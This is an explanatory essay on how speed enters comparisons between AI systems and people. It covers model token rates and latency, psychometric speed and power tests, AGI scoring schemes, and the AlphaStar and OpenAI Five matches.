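# Does speed matter when AI systems are judged superhuman?

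## How much faster are machines than people, and on which clock?

Researchers mostly compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people by results, such as how many exam questions a system gets right, how many games it wins, or how often its code works. A system that does better than people may be called "superhuman". But machines and people use time very differently, so a comparison can depend on how long each side had and exactly what was timed. Evaluators disagree about whether speed is part of ability, and they handle time in different ways. Some freeze the task while the machine computes, some give both sides the same number of hours, and some ignore time and count moves.

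GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is faster than a person in some respects and slower in others. A language model is a program that produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements by a firm that tests AI models, puts the model's output at 45 to 49 tokens a second. On its lowest effort setting, the model would write a 300-word page, or about 400 tokens, in roughly 11 seconds, including a 3-second pause before it starts. A fast typist needs two and a half minutes to type the same page.

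When objects move, the order reverses and people are faster. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives models and people 50 game and web tasks that continue while the player thinks. Astra took 3.3 to 4.0 seconds per decision, depending on the effort setting. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the AI agents (models that act through software) every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The direction of the difference is clear enough, but the exact ratio doesn't mean much, because 0.87 seconds is the gap between actions and not a reaction time. A player can tap arrow keys in a rhythm without responding to anything new. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) includes a minigame with an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, so if a model takes seconds to click, the key may no longer be there.

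### What each clock measures

Astra's 3 to 4 seconds is a *latency*, the delay between receiving an input and acting on it. Its 45 to 49 tokens a second is a *token rate*. The token rate depends on *serial speed*, which is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another. Each token in an answer depends on all the tokens before it, so adding more machines does not let a model write the end of the answer before the middle. *Wall-clock time* is the total time from start to finish, including any wait for web pages to load. It can be long even for a model that writes quickly. Astra needed about 40 minutes a task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

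Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second, about the speed the chip maker NVIDIA gives for today's most popular agentic tools. By the common rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token, that is 45 words a second, or 2,700 a minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of human speed from most of the past century. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, and the recommended pace for narrating a presentation is 160. The paper puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, which is roughly 340 to 540 words a minute at the five bits per word it uses for typing. On these figures, the model writes about 22 times as fast as an advanced typist types, 17 times as fast as a narrator talks, and 5 to 8 times as fast as a person reads.

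The word rate depends a good deal on the rule of thumb used to convert tokens to words. One participant in an online discussion of model speeds took 50 tokens a second to be about 20 words a second, or 0.4 words per token. At that ratio, the 2,700 words a minute falls to 1,440.

All of this assumes that the model starts writing the answer at once. Many current models first write out a long stretch of reasoning, and the user waits for it. At 60 tokens a second, 10,000 reasoning tokens delay the answer by 10,000 / 60, or 167 seconds. That is not an extreme case. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at each of its five effort settings, and the token rate hardly moved while everything else did:

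| Effort setting | Tokens a second | Seconds before the answer begins | Tokens used on the firm's whole test (millions) | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 5.9 | 18.2 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 36.7 | 25.6 | 55 |
| Xhigh | 47 | 96.5 | 32.3 | 55 |
| Max | 45 | 200.4 | 54.3 | 57 |

If nearly all of the 200-second wait at the top setting is reasoning, the model produces about 9,000 reasoning tokens in that time. People also react more slowly when there is more to decide, but the slowdown is gradual. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time in a simple choice task rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Zheng and Meister give a rate of about 5 bits a second for such experiments, so doubling the number of options adds roughly a fifth of a second to a person's reaction time.

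*Parallel sampling* means running many attempts at once and keeping one answer. A hundred parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each produce a million tokens in the same 167 seconds as one attempt. Their combined rate is 6,000 tokens a second. The answer may well be better, but it takes just as long to arrive.

### Where 50 tokens a second comes from

The AI researcher Ege Erdil explained the usual speed of language models in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was NVIDIA's latest AI chip. Erdil argues that a chip does nothing useful in one tick of its clock. He was responding to the popular argument that AI systems must think many orders of magnitude faster than people because a graphics processor ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying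 large grids of numbers (matrices). On NVIDIA's A100 chip, any matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, because the chip has to fetch data from memory and set up the work, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical large model has on the order of 100 layers, and each layer contains at least two multiplications that must wait for each other. The estimate is then

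100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token,

or 50 tokens a second. The chip can work on many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but no single request gets its next token any earlier.

The 100 microseconds in this calculation could be lower. Replacing it with the 4.5-microsecond floor gives 0.9 milliseconds a token, or about 1,100 tokens a second. So the limit of 50 tokens a second looks more economic than physical, because it applies to an operator who wants to keep an expensive chip busy.

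Speeds measured in 2026 support this. Astra's speed almost exactly matches Erdil's figure, and an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis page listed it at 50 to 54 tokens a second. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, however, so the agreement may be partly luck. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ran at 78 tokens a second in August 2026, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. Other deployments run much faster, which they achieved by dropping one or another of Erdil's assumptions.

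His calculation assumes that one chip performs each multiplication, but operators can split a multiplication across several chips. The makers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reached 163 tokens a second on the large model Qwen 3.5 397B by splitting the work eight ways and serving one request at a time. The chips must then exchange their partial results, and NVIDIA's engineers note that this can take as much time as the splitting saves. Their Groq 3 LPX system is designed to reduce that delay. It joins 256 specialised chips, keeps the model in fast on-chip memory, and fixes in advance the clock cycle at which each piece of data will travel, so no time is spent coordinating transfers. Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on it, a rate at which 10,000 reasoning tokens take about 3 seconds. However, NVIDIA ran the system in its own data centre,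 and the model was Gemma 4 31B, which has about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's parameters. NVIDIA gives a projected speed for a model of 2 trillion parameters.

Erdil also assumed one full pass through the model for every token. Speculative decoding relaxes this assumption by having a small, fast model draft several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the draft and keeps the tokens it accepts. Each token still depends on earlier ones, but the large model no longer needs a separate pass for each.

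Speed therefore depends on the deployment as much as on the model. KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* lists the same model, gpt-oss-120B, at 242 tokens a second from one provider and up to 3,115 from Cerebras, about 13 times as fast. Customers can also pay for speed. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison calculated that Anthropic's fast mode would cost $225 per million output tokens on long inputs, compared with $37.50 at the normal speed.

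### Why a token is not a unit of thought

These token rates seem to be a poor measure of thinking speed, because by that measure Gemma 4 on NVIDIA's hardware would be thinking about seventy times as fast as Astra. A small model does less computation for each token than a large one. Models also split text into tokens differently, so Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with one common tokenizer before comparing speeds. And the number of tokens a model uses per problem depends on its effort setting. Astra used 10.3 million tokens on the firm's test at low effort and 54.3 million at maximum, at nearly the same rate per second. Its score rose 14 points from low to maximum effort, but the step from high to xhigh used 6.7 million more tokens without raising the score.

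Measuring speed in arithmetic operations instead of tokens can reverse the comparison. Erdil assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, a single stream of text then uses at most 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, a twentieth of the brain's figure. He concludes that models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they are much better at doing many things at once. The brain estimate is rough, and it is unclear whether all of those operations should count towards what a person is thinking about.

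A commenter on the post objected that people care about how quickly a system solves things, not about operations, and that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. The reply was that "far faster" covers very different gaps: a factor of about 20 for writing text, and ten billion or more for multiplying 32-bit integers. The reply seems stronger to me.

The ratio of machine speed to human speed ranges from 20 to ten billion depending on the task, so it does not measure how fast a system thinks. It also helps little in deciding whether a mind of human quality that ran much faster would count as superintelligent.

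### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure human speed on a scale that does not depend on the task. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. For the typist, they multiply 2 words a second by 5 characters a word and by 1 bit a character. A character carries so little information because English is predictable enough that a reader can usually guess the next letter. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which they can't predict.

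The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains it as the uncertainty about the outcome that a person can eliminate per second. In typing, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder does not. Other activities have similar rates. A champion who inspects a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has identified one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which is 65 bits of information, or 11.8 bits a second. Professional StarCraft play comes to about 10 bits a second and memorising binary digits to about 5. Estimates for speech, reading and recognising objects are higher, between 28 and 50, so the figure of 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. The senses take in about a billion bits a second.

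This measure doesn't really give a fair exchange rate between people and machines, because it captures how fast choices come out but not how much work went into each one. By the typist's formula, a model that writes 45 words a second produces 225 bits a second. If the same model reasons for 10,000 tokens to answer a question with four possible answers, it produces 2 bits in 167 seconds, or about 0.012 bits a second. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves scores no higher, at 5 bits in 600 seconds.

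### What "superhuman" leaves open

Calling a system "superhuman" is a definite claim only if it specifies a group of people, a task and a set of conditions. The people may be average, expert or the best alive, and their measured performance on the same task is the *human baseline*. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had five of them attempt each task. On the web tasks, these people succeeded 7.3% of the time and Astra 52.2%. In the games, they succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. Astra was therefore superhuman on the web tasks relative to those recruits, who may have needed time to learn unfamiliar rules. People who bid in online auctions every day might have done much better.

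Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people for comparison. Astra solved 9% of Aggarwal and Welleck's minigames when they ran live and 75% when the game paused while the model computed. One author, playing live, solved 9 of a sample of 20, or 45%. The model scored well below that player in live games and well above him when the game paused for it, though one player and 20 games are a weak baseline.

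## Is speed part of ability?

Suppose two systems sit the same exam and get the same questions right, but one takes a second per question and the other takes a day. Whether they are equally able depends on what the exam is meant to measure. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and they distinguish speed tests from power tests. A *speed test* consists of easy tasks, such as crossing out each letter *a* on a page, and the score is how many a person finishes before time runs out. A *power test* has hard questions and no time limit, so the score reflects how difficult a problem the person can solve.

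The theory of power tests owes much to two American psychologists, Louis Thurstone and Harold Gulliksen. Thurstone defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of success "in infinite time". *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off When Dealing With Not Reached* quotes this definition. By it, the two systems are equally able. A test doesn't have to be endless to measure ability in this sense, because performance levels off as people slow down, until an extra hour makes no noticeable difference.

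Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) write in *Measuring universal intelligence* that psychologists usually count intelligence tests as power tests, because a less intelligent test-taker would fail many hard problems even with unlimited time. But IQ tests typically have a fixed duration, so speed still affects the score.

### What a timed score mixes together

Suppose two candidates take a one-hour exam with 30 questions. One works carefully, reaches question 20 and gets all 20 right. The other rushes through all 30 and also gets 20 right. Their scores are equal, but the careful candidate would probably gain a lot from a second hour. The hasty one might have done better by slowing down, since people can usually give up some speed for accuracy.

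The Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a model in 2007 that separates the two. It describes each person by an ability θ and a speed η, and estimates them from the answers and the response times. In simplified form, its two parts are

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

log of response time = β − η + random variation

where b is the difficulty of the question and β is how time-consuming it is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half, which is Thurstone's definition without the infinite time. When ability is one point higher, the chance is 73%. On the time side, a question that typically takes 60 seconds at η = 0 takes 30 seconds at η = 0.69. The full model also allows for guessing and for questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones more or less sharply.

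*Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models for Accuracy* states the assumption behind this split. Once ability (θ) is fixed, speed has no further effect on which answers are right, and once speed (η) is fixed, ability has no further effect on response times. Faster people may still tend to be more able than slower people, or less able. *Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence in Response* explains that the speed-accuracy trade-off holds only within one person, so it can't settle this question. Van der Linden therefore models the relation between people's speeds and abilities at a separate level.

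In this model the one-second system and the one-day system have the same θ, and their values of η differ by the logarithm of 86,400, or about 11.4. The model does not combine θ and η into a single number.

*An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes these estimates as "effective" ability and speed because they hold only for the balance the test-taker struck between speed and accuracy. If the same person had concentrated more on accuracy, the estimated ability would have been higher and the estimated speed lower. Testers don't know what balance each person chose, but for a language model it is often a setting. GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis' test rose with the effort setting and then levelled off, much as people's scores do with extra time.

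A single timed score therefore depends on ability, speed and the chosen balance between speed and accuracy, and these three cannot be separated using that score alone. An evaluator who wants to know why a system scored badly needs its response times as well as its answers, and preferably results at more than one effort setting. Even with these data, a statistical model designed for human test-takers may fit badly. *Variable Speed Across Dimensions of Ability in the Joint Model for Responses* notes that such models usually assume a person works at a constant speed throughout the test. A system that decides how long to reason about each question breaks that assumption.

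*Accounting for individual differences in speed in the discretized signed residual time* calls the model's η response speed, meaning only how quickly answers come out on this test, not how fast anyone thinks. Response speed is still a fairly stable trait in a person, but a language model's response speed changes with the provider. The 13-fold gap between providers of gpt-oss-120B would raise η by 2.6 if answer times shrank in proportion, and would leave θ unchanged.

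### Ten points out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes speed in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores a system from 0 to 100% across ten abilities worth 10% each, including speed, mathematics and working memory. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of test results.

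Their speed category is a set of speed tests in the psychologists' sense. It has ten items worth 1% each:

- searching for a target in a text or image
- comparing items side by side
- reading
- writing
- simple arithmetic
- reacting to one expected signal
- reacting to one of several signals
- spotting a subtle difference
- judging which of two things is larger or comes first
- moving a mouse pointer

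A system earns the 1% for an item if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Long "thinking" on a simple task counts towards the system's time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored 3 out of 10 on speed, with points for reading, writing and arithmetic, even though the total score rose from 27% to 57%. According to the paper, GPT-5 handled images and sound slowly and often took a long time to answer in its thinking mode. Including speed made little difference to either total. If the category is dropped and the other nine are scaled up to 100%, GPT-5 gets 60% and GPT-4 stays at 27%.

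Under this scoring, a system that writes a thousand times as fast as a person earns the same 1% as one that only keeps up. That suits a definition of human-level AI, but the score can't be used to tell whether a system is superhuman in speed. The items also lack measured human times, so each evaluator has to find out how fast the average well-educated adult is.

On simple questions, the one-day system would fail all ten items. The one-second system would pass many but not all, because a full second is too slow for pressing a button at an expected flash, which people do in about a quarter of a second. Although the one-day system is 86,400 times slower, it would score less than 10 points lower in the speed category. It could lose up to 8 more points under other abilities, which include quick recall, visual scanning and conversation without long pauses. The speed category doesn't apply to hard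 problems, so a system could spend a day on each proof and lose no points in that category, provided it did easy sums quickly.

### Keeping speed off the list

Five months later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also listed ten cognitive faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, but left out speed. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, because how fast someone solves a problem depends on their strategy and on how readily they connect the problem to what they know. But a system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection, which have nothing to do with cognition.

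They still want evaluators to measure response speed on every kind of task, because a correct answer can come too late to be useful. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it. They write that even when a task is less urgent, a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

A person's speed also depends on hardware, in the form of nerves and muscles, yet psychologists count it among human abilities. This is an obvious objection to excluding an AI system's speed from its ability because it depends on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its *harness*, the software around a model that gives it inputs, tools and memory. If a system gets credit for tools such as a calculator, it is not clear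 why it should get none for the speed of its chip.

For language models, it still seems better to report speed separately from ability. A person can't swap their nerves for faster ones, so speed is about as much a part of them as memory is. But an operator can move a model to faster chips, and a score that includes speed would then rise even though the model hadn't changed. Reporting speed separately avoids this and loses no information.

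The two systems would then have identical cognitive profiles and very different response times. For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues' profile shows what share of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms. They want people and systems to work under the same conditions, such as instructions, response format and access to tools, but they do not list time among them. The one-day system could therefore outperform 99% of people at reasoning even if those people had answered within minutes. Quoting the profile without the response times would be misleading.

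### Building the clock into the test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe went further and included time in the measure itself. They revised Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's (2007) definition of intelligence as average success across a huge range of environments, which left out efficiency. They asked how "a very slow agent" could be as intelligent as a quick one with the same result. If time doesn't count, they argue, a program that blindly tries every possibility may qualify as intelligent, and building an intelligent machine looks easier than it is. They also think a system that acts reasonably at once and improves with more time is more adaptable than one that produces nothing good until much later.

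In their test, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a reward between −1 and 1 after each one. In one example, a robot presses one of three buttons and gets no banana, one banana or two, which count as −1, 0 and 1. The environments are balanced, so an agent that acts at random earns an average reward of zero in the long run.

Accounting for speed is surprisingly hard in a test that scores agents by their rewards. Adding up all the rewards within a fixed period favours fast but unintelligent agents. An agent that averages 0.01 per action and acts 1,000 times collects 10 points, while a careful one that averages 0.9 and acts 10 times collects 9. A time limit on each action would have to suit an ape, a person and a computer program alike, and there is no obvious limit that does. Averaging the rewards per action removes the advantage of speed, but it lets an agent act fast and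 at random until its average happens to be positive, then stop and keep the score.

To close the loophole, the authors count fewer of the agent's rewards the longer it sits idle. If an agent has completed n actions, the last of them at time t, and the test has now run for a total time τ, the score is the average of only the first n* rewards, where

n* = n × t / τ, rounded down.

Suppose an agent acts once a second and receives rewards of −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Its average reward is now 0.2, so it stops. After ten seconds, n*, the number of rewards counted, is 5 × 5 / 10 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. Only the first two rewards count, so the score is −1. If the agent never acts again, n* eventually reaches zero and so does the score.

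This measure does separate the two systems. In a test of one hour, the one-day system completes no action and scores nothing. Extend the test to 100 days, and it completes 100 actions while the one-second system completes 8.64 million. If there is nothing to learn, their averages come out equal. But suppose that both need 50 actions to work out how the environment rewards them, averaging 0 before that and 1 afterwards. The one-day system then scores 0.5, and the one-second system scores almost exactly 1. They learn equally well from each action, but the faster one had far more chances to use what it had learned. (ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, also treats intelligence as efficient learning, but it counts actions rather than seconds.)

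An *anytime test* can be stopped at any moment and still return an estimate of the agent's ability, which improves the longer the test runs. The test adapts the difficulty of its environments to the agent, so agents of very different speeds and abilities can take it. The paper defines four tests, two of which are anytime tests, and one of those two leaves out physical time.

Even where time counts, the authors leave the evaluator to decide how much. Their formula multiplies the average reward by a correction that depends on the time allowed and the complexity of the environment, and the evaluator can adjust the formula to give speed more or less weight. They admit that an earlier correction of the same kind could introduce bias and be "a source of permanent discussion".

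### Unable, or only slow?

A slow system may fail a timed test even though it could have found the answer with more time. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone warns against reading such failures as a lack of ability. Firestone builds on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for language. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a slip.

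Firestone's best examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

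When people and machines are compared, Firestone recommends putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on people, and adapting the task to each where equal conditions would make no sense. He counts speed among these limits. Some researchers who study game-playing systems doubt that any such adjustment could make a comparison entirely fair, but an evaluator can at least try to find out which limit caused a failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites that paper alongside evidence that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do. A short time limit could easily be such a demand.

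An experiment with people shows how much difference a time limit can make. An *adversarial image* is a picture altered, usually slightly, so that a computer vision system misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, and vice versa. They gave each classifier a human-like limit by placing a simulated retina in front of it, which blurred the edges of the picture as the eye does.

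The researchers then limited how long people could see each photograph. The 38 participants looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, where a photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random black-and-white patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Participants had more than two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some photographs were unaltered. Others carried the same alteration turned upside down, to check whether any disturbance of that size would cause mistakes.

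Most people made more mistakes on the adversarial images. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on them than on clean photographs, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on images with the upside-down alteration. Accuracy was also lower than on clean photographs for 19 of the 24 participants who saw spiders and snakes, and for 21 of the 32 who saw broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer was right, such as when participants had to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the answer that the alteration favoured more often than chance in all three groups of images, and the effect was statistically significant in their quick responses but not in their slowest ones.

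Elsayed and colleagues say that people who can look for as long as they like mostly see the right animal, but their evidence for this is thinner. They relied on their own judgement, invited readers to look at the pictures, and surveyed 13 participants by email about one image of a spider. The alterations were also large enough to notice on the screen, unlike many that fool machines, so the experiment doesn't show that hurried people and machines see alike in general. But people who know what a cat looks like did make more mistakes when they saw an altered picture for only a fifteenth of a second, so a low score under a time limit is weak evidence that the test-taker lacks the ability.

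By Firestone's distinction, the one-day system is as competent as the one-second system because it gets the same questions right when given enough time. A tester who stopped after an hour would have recorded only failures for the one-day system.

The distinction works less well when the extra time lets a system do something new. Elsayed and colleagues think that a longer look allows later stages of the brain's visual processing to feed back to earlier ones, which a glimpse mostly prevents. They did not test this directly, and they allow that unhurried people might be just as easy to fool with images designed for them. If they are right, a longer look adds to what the person saw in the glimpse. Similarly, a language model that reasons for several minutes performs more computation rather than just writing down an answer it already had, and a faster chip fits more of that computation into the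 same deadline. With a deadline, the faster system is therefore more accurate, and the two systems count as equal only in an exam that allows a day for each question.

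## Did game-playing systems win by thinking better or by acting faster?

Players in a real-time game don't take turns, so a system that acts sooner can win without making better choices. In 2018 and 2019, two AI systems beat professional players at popular real-time games. AlphaStar, which Google's AI company DeepMind built, played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2. Both developers slowed their systems down to make the contests fairer, but players and researchers still argued about whether speed had decided the matches. The two systems left unusually detailed evidence on how speed and skill combine.

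In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in battle "micro". The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM), and professionals make more than 300.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. MaNa was one of the ten strongest players of Protoss, one of the game's three sides. TLO specialised in another side, Zerg, but played Protoss in these games.

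*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January post announcing the results, reported that the system averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, its human opponents. It took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or quicker reactions.

Many StarCraft players thought the graph was misleading. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Its researchers also published the caps on AlphaStar's actions, which they had set after consulting TLO and Blizzard, the game's maker. The software ignored any actions over a cap.

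| Period | Highest rate allowed (actions a minute) | Actions that fit in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

These caps allow short bursts of very fast play. Suppose an agent takes 4 actions a second for 55 seconds and then 10 a second for the last 5. This pattern satisfies all four caps, and its total of 270 actions for the minute is well below MaNa's average. But the agent takes 50 of those actions in the last five seconds, and if there is a battle then, it can direct each one at exactly the right unit. Critics said no person could take 50 accurate actions in that time.

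### Why human speed is hard to match

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the complaint against the replay files, which record every command. On the raw numbers, AlphaStar looks slower than MaNa in their second game. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to his 270, and in its fastest five seconds it reached 495 APM, compared with 615 in his.

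But MaNa's actions per minute (APM) peaked early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. He may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar's APM peaked in the battle that probably won it the game, while it was moving units around, concentrating fire on weak targets and lifting enemy units off the ground to disable them. Korzekwa also added pointless actions to his own play, which raised his APM from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

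A fairer comparison would count only actions in combat, so Korzekwa looked at 15 replays of matches between professionals. Their peaks over five seconds were often 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but typically 200 to 350 in combat. After excluding pointless actions and orders to the player's base, he could not say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. One professional won a match with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was almost 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and on six occasions it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds.

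Even a count of combat actions doesn't measure precision. Serral, a top professional, once made 100 actions in 10 seconds, but about a third of them came from holding down a key. AlphaStar sent the game a unit's identity and a set of coordinates instead of using a mouse and keyboard, so it couldn't misclick.

In the ten games it won, AlphaStar also had the advantage of receiving data on every visible unit on the map at once. A person sees one part of the map at a time and has to spend actions moving the camera. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar still shifted its attention from place to place about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. It then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in January. This doesn't prove that the camera caused the loss, because the prototype had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and he had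 found a weakness he could exploit repeatedly.

Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks this is harder to establish than many critics assumed. He is not an expert player, he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off. He still has fairly strong evidence that AlphaStar had a large speed advantage. The evidence that it would have lost without that advantage is weaker, because nobody replayed the matches with a tighter limit on its speed.

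### Tighter limits and a ranking

DeepMind then tested a new version of AlphaStar on the game's public server under stricter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. The new version also had to use the in-game camera, and moving it counted as an action.

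AlphaStar's reaction time had two parts. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it. It also decided in advance when to take its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds later. If an unexpected event occurs at a random moment in a 370-millisecond gap, AlphaStar observes it 185 milliseconds later on average and responds about 295 milliseconds after the event. That is close to the quarter of a second a person takes to respond to a simple visual signal. However, the gaps varied and some lasted several seconds, so AlphaStar could also react very late.

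The new cap is numerically less than half the old one, but the two may not count the same thing. According to a footnote in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post on the study, one agent action could combine selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target. The game counts that as up to three actions, so 22 agent actions in five seconds could register as 792 APM.

In practice AlphaStar was slower than that. When it played Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, compared with 165 for the people in the study's data. Its fastest bursts were slower than theirs, at 503 a minute compared with 739 (both at the 99.9th percentile). The comparison of bursts may share a weakness of the January graph, since people can produce very high rates by holding down a key.

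AlphaStar played anonymously against people who had agreed that they might face it. The final version won 61 of 90 games. Its ratings with the game's three sides were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Under these limits, it was superhuman relative to nearly all ranked players, but not the best. The researchers tested their rating method on TLO's recent games and got 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's highest rating. David Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, said that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

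The new agents also had to use a camera and play on four maps against opponents using all three sides, whereas the earlier ones had played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. The difference between the 10–0 record and these ratings therefore doesn't show how much speed mattered.

It is also unclear whether the new limits completely removed the speed advantage. TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, but he co-authored the study, so his assessment was not independent. According to Scientific American, players who watched replays noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

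### What happened when DeepMind changed the cap

Vinyals and colleagues also trained separate agents under different caps, using one map and only Protoss. They rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. The ratings are similar to chess ratings, with zero set as the score of an agent that never acts.

| Cap relative to the standard one | Agent actions allowed in 5 seconds | Rating |
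|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | no limit | 1,392 |

Halving the cap on actions made almost no difference, but cutting it to a tenth made the agent much weaker. Surprisingly, agents allowed more actions did worse. By the paper's formula, the agent with the standard cap would win around 60% of games against the one allowed twice as many actions. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent with more actions may spend its training refining its control of units instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

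This is good evidence that the later AlphaStar did not depend on using every action its cap allowed, but it doesn't show that speed is useless. Each agent learned under its own cap with limited training, and the fast agents might have learned strategy too if they had trained longer. The opponents were also AI agents, and a burst of precise commands might work much better against a person, who can't match it.

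### OpenAI Five and the 200-millisecond delay

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. At first, OpenAI Five could react in about 80 milliseconds. OpenAI's Greg Brockman derives the number in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The system observed the game once every four frames, so it registered an event 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames late, or 1.5 on average. It could respond one frame after that. At 33 milliseconds a frame, the average reaction time was

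2.5 frames × 33 milliseconds = 82.5 milliseconds.

Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time to 200 milliseconds. OpenAI saw no evidence that this changed how the system played, and attributed its strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. The system then won a best-of-three match against a team from the 99.95th percentile of players, four of whom had played professionally (OpenAI, 2018). It lost the third game after the audience deliberately gave it bad heroes.

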